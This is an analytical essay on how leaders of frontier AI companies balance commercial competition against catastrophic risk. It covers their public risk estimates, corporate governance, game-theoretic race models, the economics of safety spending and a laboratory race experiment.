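# How leaders of AI companies weigh commercial gain against catastrophic risk

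## The decisions, the people who make them, and what can be known about their reasons

Frontier AI companies train the most capable general AI models. The leading American ones are OpenAI, under its chief executive, Sam Altman; Anthropic, under Dario Amodei; Google DeepMind, under Demis Hassabis; Meta, under Mark Zuckerberg; and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), under Elon Musk. DeepSeek, which Liang Wenfeng founded in Hangzhou in 2023, is one of the best-known Chinese developers. Several of these people have said publicly that AI carries a catastrophic risk, meaning a chance of mass death, lasting loss of human control, or harm on a similar scale, and all of them continue to build it. Umoh (2026), in *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous*, describes them as fearing a race they are also trying to win.

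### The recurring decisions

Each AI company repeatedly faces a few decisions that involve both commercial gain and catastrophic risk. One is whether to start a training run, the months of computation that produce a new model. Leaders commit the money and the chips before anyone knows what the model will be able to do. Some of the danger may begin at this stage, well before release. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) points out in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* that staff have to run a model inside the company to test it, so the testers would be the first people exposed to a model that is dangerously good at manipulation.

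Someone must then decide whether to release the model. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it concluded in its technical report that the model was "probably not yet capable of" replicating itself and gathering resources on its own, and added that these risks needed further research. Häggström compares this with the Manhattan Project, where physicists thought a nuclear explosion was very unlikely to ignite the atmosphere and called for more work on the question, but the test went ahead anyway. The parallel is a little looser than he makes it, since the report he quotes is dated 1946, after the July 1945 test.

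A leader can also pause a training run or hold back a finished model, giving up some revenue and weakening the company's position against rivals. Leaders face a similar choice over contracts, especially with governments. When Hassabis joined Google, he obtained a pledge that nobody would use DeepMind's AI for military or weapons purposes. TIME's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* reports that ten years later the pledge was gone and Google was selling services that include DeepMind's AI to militaries, including those of the United States and Israel.

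The remaining decision is whether to change a safety rule. Most of these companies have a safety framework, a set of published rules linking a model's dangerous abilities to required safeguards. OpenAI wrote its own framework and can change it. The first version, from December 2023, graded each model from low to critical in four areas (cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy). The worst of the four grades became the model's overall grade, which limited what OpenAI could do with the model.

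Companies make these decisions repeatedly, so a risk that seems tolerable once may not be tolerable over many releases. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has proposed the name "Faust parameter" for the highest probability of extinction a person would accept in exchange for advanced AI, and put his own at 2 percent. Häggström objects to applying such a figure to each release separately. If every release carries an independent risk *p*, the chance of at least one catastrophe in *n* releases is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is 2 percent, this chance passes one half at the 35th release, and several companies are releasing models at once.

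### Who controls the companies

How far a leader decides alone depends on who can overrule them. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must by law balance shareholders' profit against a stated public purpose. A separate trust, whose members hold no shares in the company, elects some of its directors. OpenAI's business is also a public benefit corporation, but a nonprofit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints its board, while Microsoft and other investors hold much of the equity. Both companies' boards can in principle dismiss the chief executive, and OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023, though he returned within days. Google DeepMind is a division of Alphabet, a listed company, so Hassabis has superiors. He also depends on them for computing power, which according to TIME gives Google more leverage over him than he might like to admit. Three other founders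 control their companies, so a shareholder vote is unlikely to stop any of them if he decides to race. Zuckerberg owns 13 percent of Meta but controls 61 percent of its votes, according to a 2026 *Fortune* headline. Musk controls SpaceXAI through his rocket company, SpaceX, and Liang controls DeepSeek, which grew out of his hedge fund.

### What the leaders have said about the risk

People in the industry use "p(doom)" for a person's stated probability that AI causes a catastrophe. Amodei has given such figures more readily than any other chief executive on the list. In July 2023 he told Fortune (2023) that he guessed things would go really well, but that there was a risk, "maybe 10% or 20%", that they would go wrong. By October he was putting the chance that "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at between 10 and 25 percent, as quoted in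 Newcomer's *AI Kills Us All (with Daniel H. Wilson)* (2023). When an interviewer asked for his p(doom) on 17 September 2025, he said that he hated the term and then gave a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly", according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). The three estimates describe different events, from going wrong, to catastrophe for civilisation, to going very badly, and the last figure is at the top of the October 2023 range, so they don't show that his estimate rose.

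Musk's estimate is less well documented. Shontell (2026), in *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview*, puts it between 10 and 20 percent, and Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, puts it at around 20 percent. Neither source quotes Musk on the estimate or dates it.

Altman avoids putting a number on the risk. In interviews in 2023 he described the worst case as "lights out for all of us". When a reporter on Capitol Hill asked him on 30 July 2026 for the percentage chance that AI wipes out humanity, he answered "very low" and would not give a figure or a range, according to TMZ's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Won't Put a Number on A.I. Wiping Out Humanity* (2026). Five weeks later he told Axios (2026) that the next generation of models would be "sobering for everybody". Later in September he spoke of "two ways AI progress could go very badly", a remark quoted at the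 top of Scribner's *Sam Altman reveals the 2 AI threats that scare him most* (2026). These statements need not conflict, since extinction is a narrower outcome than things going very badly, but the remarks alone don't show whether he changed his mind over the summer or spoke differently to a different audience.

Hassabis also declines to give a number for the risk. In July 2025, he said in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Demis Hassabis* that any figure would imply a precision that does not exist, but that the risk is "definitely non-zero and it's probably non-negligible". He argued that this called for "cautious optimism", because he would worry about how humanity could deal with climate, disease and scarcity without AI, and he thought research on the risks needed perhaps ten times more effort. In June 2026, at an event hosted by Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), he worried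 about a "race to the bottom" among the leading labs. His colleague Lila Ibrahim called the odds of AI wiping out the human race "not zero" but disagreed with Musk's prediction, in Fortune's *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out* (2026).

Some leaders reject the worry about catastrophe, or have in the past. Zuckerberg said in a 2017 broadcast that it was irresponsible to drum up doomsday scenarios. Yann LeCun, for years Meta's chief AI scientist and now the founder of AMI Labs, says that any estimate of the risk is a wild guess and that doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Liang rarely speaks in public and has offered no comparable estimate.

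These numbers are subjective estimates. Scribner notes that some people mean extinction by "doom", while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose research underlies modern AI, gives a figure of 10 to 20 percent, but he told CNN in August 2026 that anybody who estimates such probabilities "is really just making a wild guess". Still, the chief executives' figures are not unusual. In a survey by MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland, experts put the likelihood of catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities between 2025 and 2030 at 21.5 percent if companies carry on as they are.

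Altman, Hassabis and Amodei also signed a joint statement, published in May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit. Its single sentence declares that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction Industry Leaders Warn* reported that the three were among more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers who signed. The signatories on the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* also include OpenAI's then chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg, Microsoft's chief technology officer Kevin Scott, and two co-founders of xAI, Igor Babuschkin and Tony Wu. Chinese academics from Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences signed too. Meta's executives did not, as the announcement *Statement on AI Extinction* noted at the time.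 The statement doesn't commit its signatories to do anything, so signing it required little of them.

### Why ignorance cannot be the explanation

Häggström calls it untenable to suppose that the leaders of AI companies have not noticed the danger, though this would be the most charitable explanation for taking a reckless risk, because they have said so much about it. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed a statement about extinction, and Amodei has given a numerical estimate of the risk. Any explanation of their decisions has to be compatible with their having thought about the worst outcome repeatedly for years.

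The argument works only for leaders who have voiced the fear, and someone who has considered the risk and dismissed it, as LeCun has, is not ignorant either, but disagrees. It also doesn't show how much knowing the risk affects a leader's decisions. A leader might think the benefits outweigh the risk, which is roughly what Hassabis says. He might know the risk without acting on it, as many smokers do with cancer, or he might voice the fear without quite believing it. Häggström suggests four other explanations and believes that all of them contribute: the thought that someone else will build it anyway, the belief that one's own company is the safest builder, a confident "we can handle it" culture, and short-term market incentives. His evidence, which consists of company histories and scattered quotations, makes each explanation plausible but doesn't show how much any one matters.

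### What counts as evidence of motive

Evidence about a leader's motives is useful to the extent that leaders who care mainly about safety and leaders who care mainly about winning would produce it with different probabilities. By Bayes' rule, an observer should multiply their prior odds that a leader cares mainly about safety by the first probability divided by the second. If, to use invented numbers, a leader who cares mainly about safety would issue a public warning 90 percent of the time and one who cares mainly about winning would do so 80 percent of the time, an observer who began at even odds should move only to 53 percent after seeing a warning. For an act with probabilities of 30 percent and 5 percent, the same observer should move to 86 percent.

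Public statements are weak evidence by this test, because warnings can help a company as well as embarrass it. In September 2026 the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger posted a warning about AI and extinction, weeks before a planned stock-market flotation that could value the company at $2 trillion. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that commentators cast the post as either a communications gaffe or calculated fear marketing. Amodei met the same suspicion at the Council on Foreign Relations, where his host, Michael Froman, told him that a cynic would call Anthropic's mission marketing and asked for specific examples. Leaders' statements about their own motives are no better as evidence. In Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), Altman says that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast OpenAI moves,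 and he told Shontell that he would have no problem standing up to investors if he needed to pause or stop. A leader would say this whether or not it was true. These remarks, like the calls to slow down that he and Amodei made that month, are useful mainly as a standard for judging later conduct.

Private records, such as the messages and diaries disclosed in lawsuits, deserve more weight than public statements because their writers did not expect the public to read them. They are still an imperfect guide to what the writers thought. Someone writing a private message may be trying to reassure a co-founder or persuade a donor, and the parties to a lawsuit choose which pages to put before the court.

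Even better evidence comes from leaders giving up something that a person indifferent to safety would have kept, but it is hard to establish how much they gave up. Altman told Shontell that OpenAI's flotation was "ill-timed" given the safety concerns and would not happen before 2027. Delay hurts shareholders who want to sell, so it is stronger evidence than a warning. But companies postpone flotations for many reasons, and postponement does not by itself slow any training run. Amodei's departure from OpenAI at the end of 2020 is similarly mixed evidence, because he gave up a senior post but gained a company of his own.

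A psychologist can randomly assign some volunteers to profit from a conclusion and test whether they come to believe it more. Such an experiment can show cause and effect, which no chief executive's record can do. However, the volunteers are usually students or ordinary employees playing for small sums. The results support the claim that a pressure tends to push people in a certain direction, but they cannot show that it moved Amodei on a particular day.

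### Why diagnosis from a distance is unsound

Commentators often explain the leaders' decisions by their personalities, calling them narcissists or men with a messiah complex. Since 1973 the American Psychiatric Association has held it unethical for its members to offer a professional opinion on a public figure they have not examined. The rule followed a 1964 magazine article reporting that more than a thousand American psychiatrists, hardly any of whom had met the presidential candidate Barry Goldwater, judged him psychologically unfit for office. Goldwater won a libel suit over the article.

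The objection is about evidence as well as manners. Outsiders see a performance that a chief executive and his staff have prepared. Häggström, who calls speculation about other people's psychology "fraught and potentially uncharitable", remarks that Altman comes across as distant and opaque throughout a recent biography, and a reader of interviews has far less to go on than a biographer. Outsiders also cannot infer the motive from the conduct, because a vain man, a frightened one and a sincere altruist who thinks his rivals are worse might all start the next training run.

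Personality also probably explains less than it seems to. Amodei puts the risk of catastrophe at 25 percent, Altman calls it "very low", Hassabis will not give a number and Zuckerberg has scoffed at the whole subject, yet all four run companies that compete to build more capable models. Something in their shared situation is the more likely cause of this similar behavior, unless people who rise to lead such companies tend to share some trait that their public statements hide.

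## Why a leader who fears catastrophe may still race

Each leader must choose without controlling what the others do. That alone can lead someone to help build what he fears, even if he is neither greedy nor deceiving himself. A small numerical example shows how.

### A two-company example

In a hypothetical case with invented numbers, two companies are deciding whether to build a very powerful AI system. If neither builds it, nothing changes, and each company's leader values the outcome at 0. If one company builds it first, and safely, its leader gets 1 and the other leader gets minus 1, because a rival now holds whatever power the system brings. If the system causes a catastrophe, both leaders get minus 9, whoever built it. If both companies build, each is equally likely to finish first. These numbers describe leaders who mind a catastrophe nine times as much as they want to win.

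Let *p* be the probability that the system causes a catastrophe if built. A company that builds alone can expect (1 − *p*) − 9*p* = 1 − 10*p*. If both build, the chances of winning and losing balance out, and each can expect −9*p*. A company that waits while its rival builds can expect −(1 − *p*) − 9*p* = −1 − 8*p*.

| What happens | Value to company A at 5 percent risk | Value to company A at 20 percent risk |
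|---|---|---|
| Neither builds | 0 | 0 |
| Only A builds | 0.5 | −1.0 |
| Both build | −0.45 | −1.8 |
| Only B builds | −1.4 | −2.6 |

At 5 percent, whatever B does, A does better by building. Building gets A 0.5 instead of 0 if B waits, and −0.45 instead of −1.4 if B builds. B reasons the same way, so both build and end up at −0.45, when they could have had 0 if both had waited. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to wait is worth little unless somebody can punish the company that breaks it.

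At a 20 percent risk, A's best choice depends on B. If B waits, A should wait too, since building alone is worth −1.0. If B builds, A does better by building, at −1.8, than by waiting, at −2.6. This is a stag hunt, a game in which each side prefers to wait if the other waits and to race if the other races. Neither company wants to cheat on an agreement to wait, so each needs confidence that the other will keep it. At a 20 percent risk, A should wait only if it thinks B is more than 44 percent likely to wait. At a 25 percent risk, that threshold falls to about 33 percent.

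The game changes from one kind to the other when building alone is worth the same as nobody building, which is worth zero. If W is the value of winning, D the loss from a catastrophe, and *p* the probability of one, building alone is worth (1 − *p*)W − *p*D. This is zero when *p* = W/(W + D). For a leader who thinks a catastrophe would be 9 times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10 percent. It falls to 1 percent if the leader thinks a catastrophe would be 99 times as bad, and rises to 50 percent if the leader thinks the two are equally large.

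The cost of losing to a rival does not appear in the formula, so fear of defeat cannot turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, but it does make restraint harder. At a 20 percent risk, if losing were worth minus 3 instead of minus 1, A would need to be 62 percent confident that B would wait, not 44 percent, before waiting made sense. The formula's threshold does rise if a leader thinks a world without advanced AI would be bad, as Hassabis does when he worries about disease and climate. Valuing that world at minus 0.5 instead of 0 raises the threshold from 10 to 15 percent.

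With these payoffs, Amodei's estimate of 25 percent would fall well within the range where the race is a stag hunt, and Musk's reported 10 to 20 percent would fall at the edge of that range or inside it. This is only suggestive, because their figures cover everything that might go wrong with AI, whoever builds it, and nobody knows how they would value winning and losing.

Some of what AI leaders say fits a stag hunt. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, open with an exchange at Davos in January 2026, when an interviewer asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Amodei agreed ("I would prefer that"), but added that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement". Fudenberg and Koh take this to mean that each company would slow down only if its rivals did. But someone in a prisoner's dilemma would also welcome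 a pause that bound everybody. Telling the two apart would require knowing whether Amodei would stay paused if his rivals had paused and nobody could punish him for resuming.

### When the catastrophe drops out of the decision

When B builds at a 20 percent risk, A gains 0.8 by building too. At a risk of *p*, the gain is 1 − *p*. It does not include the 9 because both companies suffer the catastrophe whichever of them causes it, so making the catastrophe ten times worse would not change A's choice. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, calls this the cancellation effect and uses it to work out when a competitor would deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the mental work people do.

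In his model, V is the value of the system, I is the cost of building it, and π is the probability that it turns out safe, which rises with the time spent on safety research. S is the share of the value that goes to whoever comes second. The competitor that deploys first can expect

(1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I,

and the one that comes second can expect

SπV − (1 − π)D.

Going first is better when the upper expression is larger than the lower one. The catastrophe term, (1 − π)D, is in both, so it cancels, leaving the condition V > I / ((1 − 2S)π). If a competitor had no rival, it would deploy only if deploying were better than doing nothing. The upper expression would then have to be above zero, which requires V > (I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − S)π). Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region". Inside it, a competitor deploys even though it expects to lose by doing so, because it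 expects to lose more by letting the other go first.

The two-company example shows how wide the region can be. Suppose the system has an 80 percent chance of being safe, a catastrophe costs 9, building the system costs 0.1 and the loser gets nothing. A company with a rival then deploys if the prize is worth more than 0.125, while a company without one deploys only if it is worth more than 2.375. With a prize of 1, deploying has an expected value of −1.1, compared with −1.8 for coming second. If the catastrophe cost doubles to 18, the lower limit stays at 0.125 and the upper one rises to 4.625, which widens the range of prizes for which companies deploy at an expected loss.

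Leaders who trust themselves more than their rivals have a further reason to hurry. If a leader thinks his own system has an 80 percent chance of being safe and his rival's has a 70 percent chance, then going first lowers the chance of catastrophe by 10 percentage points, which is worth 0.9 to him. Tan calls this gain the saviour premium. Here it exceeds the 0.8 he expects from the prize, and it grows with his fear of catastrophe. Tan concludes that the people most worried about AI may have the strongest reason to race, provided they also think their rivals are careless. He also predicts that a "warning shot", a serious but survivable accident, would not slow the race. This can be checked against how the companies behave after real incidents.

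The cancellation depends on the rival deploying anyway. Tan acknowledges this when he contrasts his model with one that Abraham, Kavner and Moon published in 2025 at RAND, an American research institute. They looked at the choice before a race begins and found that restraint can be stable once the expected loss from catastrophe exceeds the advantage of moving first, which is essentially the stag hunt above. Tan assumes that the race is already under way and that the rival will accelerate regardless. If the rival would instead stop when the other side stopped, his comparison is the wrong one.

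Tan also compares going first with coming second at a single moment, when the system is equally likely to be safe in either case. But if a company holds back today, its rival may not deploy until six months later, after six more months of safety research, which by Tan's own assumption would make the system safer. In the example, holding back becomes the better choice if the delay raises the probability of a safe system from 80 to about 88 percent. Whether a few months could achieve that much is an empirical question.

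### Speed, safety and the number of rivals

Besides choosing whether to build or wait, a company decides how careful to be. Models of that choice go back to "Racing to the Precipice" (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016). In that model, as *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022) describes it, each team starts with some capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Each unit of safety lowers its performance by one unit. The team with the highest performance wins, and the probability that its system works without disaster equals the team's safety level.

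How much safety the teams give up depends on what the model calls enmity. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes this as a number from 0 to 1 that measures how bad a team considers a rival's victory compared with a disaster. At 0, a team is as happy for a rival to win safely as to win itself, so no team has a reason to cut safety. At 1, losing is as bad as a disaster. The race is most dangerous when enmity is high and the teams are close in capability. Suppose two teams know each other's capability and one is ahead by 0.1. At an enmity of 1, the team behind would give up all its safety to win, so the team ahead can keep a safety level of only 0.1 and still win, and the race ends in disaster nine times out of ten. At an enmity of 0.5, the team behind concedes before cutting all its safety, and the winner can keep a safety level of 0.2.

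*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models how the number of competing companies affects the race. Each company divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays arrival. In the model, when the same total resources are spread over more companies, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

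They also find that achieving AGI has positive expected value for a company below a critical market size and negative expected value above it, but that companies race even when it is negative. A variant of the two-company example illustrates this. The risk is still 5 percent, but losing the race has a value of zero, so only winning and catastrophe count. With two companies in the race, each can expect 0.95/2 − 0.45, or about 0.03. With three, each can expect 0.95/3 − 0.45, or about −0.13. A company that stays out still faces the risk of catastrophe and can expect −0.45, so all three race even though each expects a net loss. (In the full model, the third company would also raise the risk, which would lower the expected value further.) Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she teaches, that companies "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

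More resources per company always bring AGI closer. When there are few competitors, extra resources can also make AGI safer, because companies can spend more on both speed and safety. But once competitors exceed the critical number, extra resources raise the risk. A government that restricted chips without considering how many companies are competing could therefore make AGI more dangerous.

In the model, a single company may be able to improve things by convincing its rivals that it will invest more in safety and move more slowly. The rivals should then slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. Convincing them is hard because a company that writes its own safety rules can usually rewrite them. This also gives leaders a reason to want regulation, since a rule that binds everyone relieves each company of the pressure to sacrifice safety. Bueno de Mesquita therefore warns against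 reading every call for regulation as public-spirited restraint.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, is pessimistic about how much one careful company could achieve. He models three companies going from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human experts in every field. If they race, they take 18 months and face a 75 percent probability of catastrophe. Under a common limit on research, chosen to serve their joint interest, they would take 69 months and face a 4.1 percent probability. If only one company adopts the slower pace, the others slow down partway, and the industry gets part of the benefit. Halving research delays arrival only from 18 months to about 22, because the supply of computing power keeps growing in the meantime.

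Gan attributes the haste to the contest for the prize and to each company bearing only part of the danger its own speed creates. In his calculation, the contest accounts for 65 percent of the difference in risk if the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 75 percent, and 44 percent if it is 25 percent. These figures illustrate a scenario and are not estimates. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan sets the strength of the contest so that the racing companies spend half their computing power on research. His calculation shows how strong the contest would have to be to explain that pace, but it isn't independent evidence that the contest is that strong.

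### What lower risk would be worth

The models explain why companies might spend too little on safety, but not how much would be enough. The Stanford economist Charles Jones tried to work this out for society as a whole in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). He writes that during the Covid-19 pandemic, Americans gave up about 4 percent of GDP in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least as large. American government agencies value a life at around $10 million when they write safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual GDP per person.

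A society should spend less on safety if the spending achieves little. In Jones's model, the ratio of safety spending to consumption should equal the product of three numbers: the responsiveness of the risk to spending, the size of the risk, and the value of a person's remaining life measured in years of consumption. He starts with deliberately low values. If 1 percent more spending cuts the risk by 0.01 percent of its level, the risk is 1 percent, and a person's remaining life is worth 180 years of consumption, the ratio should be 1.8 percent. His fuller baseline calculation gives 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years, or 8.3 percent if the risk is halved to 0.5 percent. Across simulations with randomly drawn assumptions, the average is above 8 percent, and most scenarios justify at least 1 percent. None of these calculations includes the value of future generations.

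The weakest number in Jones's estimate is how much a given amount spent on safety research reduces the risk, because nobody has measured it. He finds that spending nothing can be right if the risk is low and the research ineffective. He also assumes that companies will develop AI, so his estimate can't be used to judge whether they should slow down. But it does illustrate the gap between private and public incentives. On his figures, a company that lowered the risk of extinction by one percentage point would give every American a benefit worth $100,000. The company would pay the whole cost, might lose ground to its rivals, and couldn't charge for the benefit.

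### How much depends on the assumptions

Most of these models give the winner nearly everything. The pressure to build when a rival is building comes from the gap between the winner's and loser's payoffs, which is 2 in the two-company example. If the loser got 0.8 instead of minus 1, the gain from joining the race at a 20 percent risk would fall from 0.8 to 0.08, and a small cost of racing would cancel it. In Tan's model, with the numbers used above, the loser would need about 49 percent of the prize for the suicide region to disappear. For this reason he favours a windfall clause, an agreement to share the profits from AGI, alongside financial penalties for deploying an unsafe system.

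Tan argues that AGI would let its owner dominate everyone else, militarily as well as economically. He is writing about competition between sovereign states, and the argument suits them better than companies, because a company that loses to a domestic rival may lose its investors' money but doesn't lose a war. Several companies also sell competing models today, so no lead has yet been decisive. But their leaders may believe that a future lead will be, and that belief is enough to produce the race. "Racing to the Precipice" assumes that the slightest advantage guarantees victory. Emery and colleagues call that assumption extreme, and find that the danger generally grows as a small lead becomes more decisive.

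Real rivals are also unequal. In the two-company example, even a company with only one chance in ten of winning still gains 0.16 by building when its rival builds at a 20 percent risk, as long as racing itself costs nothing. The gap between rivals affects their choices about safety more. Emery and colleagues find that companies compete less when they learn that they are far apart, and cut corners when they learn that they are close. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman had concluded that teams can be more dangerous when they know each other's capabilities. According to Emery and colleagues, this holds only when small leads are highly decisive, and openness is often safer in noisier races. The title of *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) suggests that a company that is behind may also behave less safely than its odds alone would predict.

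The example also assumes that everyone knows the risk and agrees on it. Suppose instead that one leader puts it at 5 percent and the other at 20 percent. The optimist will build whatever the pessimist does. If the pessimist knows this, he expects −1.8 from building and −2.6 from holding back, so he builds too. One optimist is therefore enough to start a race that the pessimist wanted to avoid. Amodei and Altman seem to disagree by at least this much. A pessimist might therefore do more to prevent a race by changing his rival's mind about the danger than by promising to hold back himself.

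The risk may also depend on how many companies build. If a second builder raised it from 20 percent to more than about 29 percent, waiting would be the better choice even against a rival that builds. A second builder could add to the risk because the two companies hurry each other, or because the loser's system can cause a disaster as well as the winner's. Emery and colleagues study the second possibility and find that it makes matters worse. Companies that fall behind are the most likely to cut corners, and each company is tempted to rely on the others' caution. A leader who considered only his own effect on the total risk would have a reason to stay out, but one who ignored that effect would race.

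### Repeated choices

A leader who slows down can watch what his rivals do and speed up again. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can change their speed at any moment. A safety line, which represents the state of safety research, rises steadily but more slowly than the companies can advance. While the more capable company is above the line, a disaster that would end both companies' profits can strike at any time. Pacing means slowing down to stay at the line.

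Each company's profits grow at a rate α with its own capability and shrink at a rate β with its rival's. The safety line rises at a speed *g*, where 1 is the fastest a company can go. The companies' behavior depends on the effective hazard, roughly the rate of disaster they would face if they raced on from the line. If it is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), the extra profit from growing together outweighs the danger, and pacing cannot last. If it is above (1 − *g*)α, a company does better by slowing down even if its rival never does, so a race in which both always go at full speed cannot last. Between these values, either racing or pacing can last.

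In one illustration, the two limits are 0.5 and 1, and the hazard is 0.9. A company with a small lead can race at once or keep to the safety line until its rival catches up. If the rival will race regardless, keeping to the line is worth 0.3396 and racing is worth 0.3448, so the company races for a gain of only about 1.5 percent. If the rival will also hold back once it catches up, the company slows down. The same danger and the same profits can lead to either outcome, depending on what each company expects of the other.

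This differs from Tan's result, in which no amount of danger deters anyone. Fudenberg and Koh make the danger depend on how far the leading company has gone, so that company makes everyone safer by slowing down, at least until its rival catches up. In Tan's model, the rival immediately deploys an equally dangerous system. Which model is more accurate depends on how far ahead the leading company is and how quickly others could copy it. Even in the more hopeful model, pacing works only if the companies haven't gone too far past the safety line. Beyond a certain distance, they keep racing because they would lose too much by waiting for safety research to catch up.

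Pacing also depends on companies seeing each other's progress. Companies use their newest models internally before releasing them, so a company could race during that time while appearing to keep pace. Fudenberg and Koh find that, at intermediate levels of danger, pacing survives only if this delay is short enough, because a longer one lets a company that cheats build a lasting lead before its rival reacts. They suggest that outside evaluators with access to unreleased models could shorten the delay.

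In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh examine a harsher case, in which a company that stops cannot restart. If each company immediately sees the other stop, both stop by a definite point. If detection is slow enough, both may race forever, which makes disaster certain. When each company thinks it too likely that the other is the kind that never stops, every equilibrium ends in disaster, even if both would have preferred to stop together. With moderate trust, stopping immediately and racing to disaster are both possible. Faster detection can then do harm at first, because it tempts each company to wait until it sees the other stop. Both reliably stop immediately only when detection is faster still.

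## Confidence, selection and the fear of falling behind

The formal race models assume that leaders weigh probabilities and payoffs correctly. Real executives may respond more to whether they are winning, or trust their own judgement too much, and the work may attract people with these tendencies. Psychologists and economists have studied each possibility, though mostly in people who have never run an AI company.

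### A race between volunteers

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, published in July 2026, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han had pairs of volunteers play rival companies racing to "technological supremacy". They recruited the volunteers through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. In every round, both players simultaneously chose Safe or Unsafe development. A Safe choice moved a player forward 1 step and an Unsafe choice 1.5 steps. Unsafe also earned more points in that round, 2.4 instead of 1 against a rival who chose Safe and 2 instead of 0.6 against one who chose Unsafe. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. When the race ended, the player who had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

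A player who won or tied could suffer a setback that wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, which the experimenters varied between groups. With a maximum of 90 percent, two players who always chose Unsafe could each expect about 7 points from a race of average length, compared with 59 each if both always chose Safe.

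Many players chose Unsafe anyway. The main analysis covers 338 participants, who made 2,888 choices after the first round. They chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and about 56 percent of the time when it was 60 or 90 percent.

Before collecting any data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered a prediction that players would be more careful at 90 percent risk than at 60 percent. They also predicted that a player's general taste for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, would predict how often that player chose Unsafe. Both predictions failed. After seeing the first results, they added a 10 percent group, which chose Unsafe somewhat more often than the others, so the level of danger had some effect.

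The two researchers then looked for patterns they had not predicted. The clearest was that players tended to follow their rivals. In one of their statistical models, the odds of an Unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high after the rival had chosen Unsafe as after a Safe choice by the rival. Being behind also seemed to matter. When both players had just chosen Safe, the odds that a player would choose Unsafe were about a third higher for each step the player was behind.

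The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The effect is statistically significant when the model includes each player's first-round choice (p = 0.048), but not when that choice is left out (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimate is reversed, with those ahead slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again. The evidence that players copy their rivals is stronger, but in a model that gives each pair its own baseline, the estimate falls by more than half and narrowly misses significance. Some of the apparent copying may therefore reflect differences between pairs.

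The most useful finding for executives may be that, contrary to prediction, players who liked gambles were no more likely to choose Unsafe. A leader who races therefore need not have an unusual appetite for risk. But the experiment can't show that competition makes people careless, because it had no group of players without a rival. Players also never had to decide whether to endanger other people, because a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, while an AI catastrophe would hurt everyone. They could see exactly how careful their rival had been in the last round, which a chief executive can't. The stakes were also tiny, with a bonus of at most £5.

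### Below target

The idea that people take more risk when they are behind is much older than the AI race. In *Managerial Perspectives on Risk and Risk Taking* (1987), James March and Zur Shapira compared decision theory with studies of how executives treat risk. In decision theory, people weigh each possible outcome by its probability, but the executives were "quite insensitive" to probability estimates. They paid attention to critical performance targets and distinguished sharply between taking risks and gambling.

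Later researchers call such a target an aspiration level, the result a decision-maker treats as success. A company may base it on its own past results or its rivals'. Managers protect what they have when results are above the target, but when results are below it, they feel they are losing and accept more risk to catch up.

If AI leaders resemble these managers, their p(doom) figures may have little effect on their decisions. The difference between Amodei's estimate and Musk's matters a great deal in some of the race models, but it would matter much less to a leader who mainly watches whether a rival has the better AI system.

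Laughhunn, Payne and Crum (1980), in *Managerial Risk Preferences for Below-Target Returns*, tested how a target affected risk-taking among 224 managers from the United States, Canada and Europe. A typical choice was between a certain loss of $10 and an even chance of losing $20 or nothing. Both options lose $10 on average, so preferring the gamble shows a preference for risk. The target was zero, so neither option could exceed it, and 71 percent of the managers were risk-seeking. The researchers then told 75 of them that the largest loss, now $20 million of their company's money, would cause severe liquidity problems and possibly bankruptcy. Of these managers, 64 percent switched to avoiding risk. The choices were hypothetical, but they suggest that managers who fall below a target become less willing to take risks when ruin is possible.

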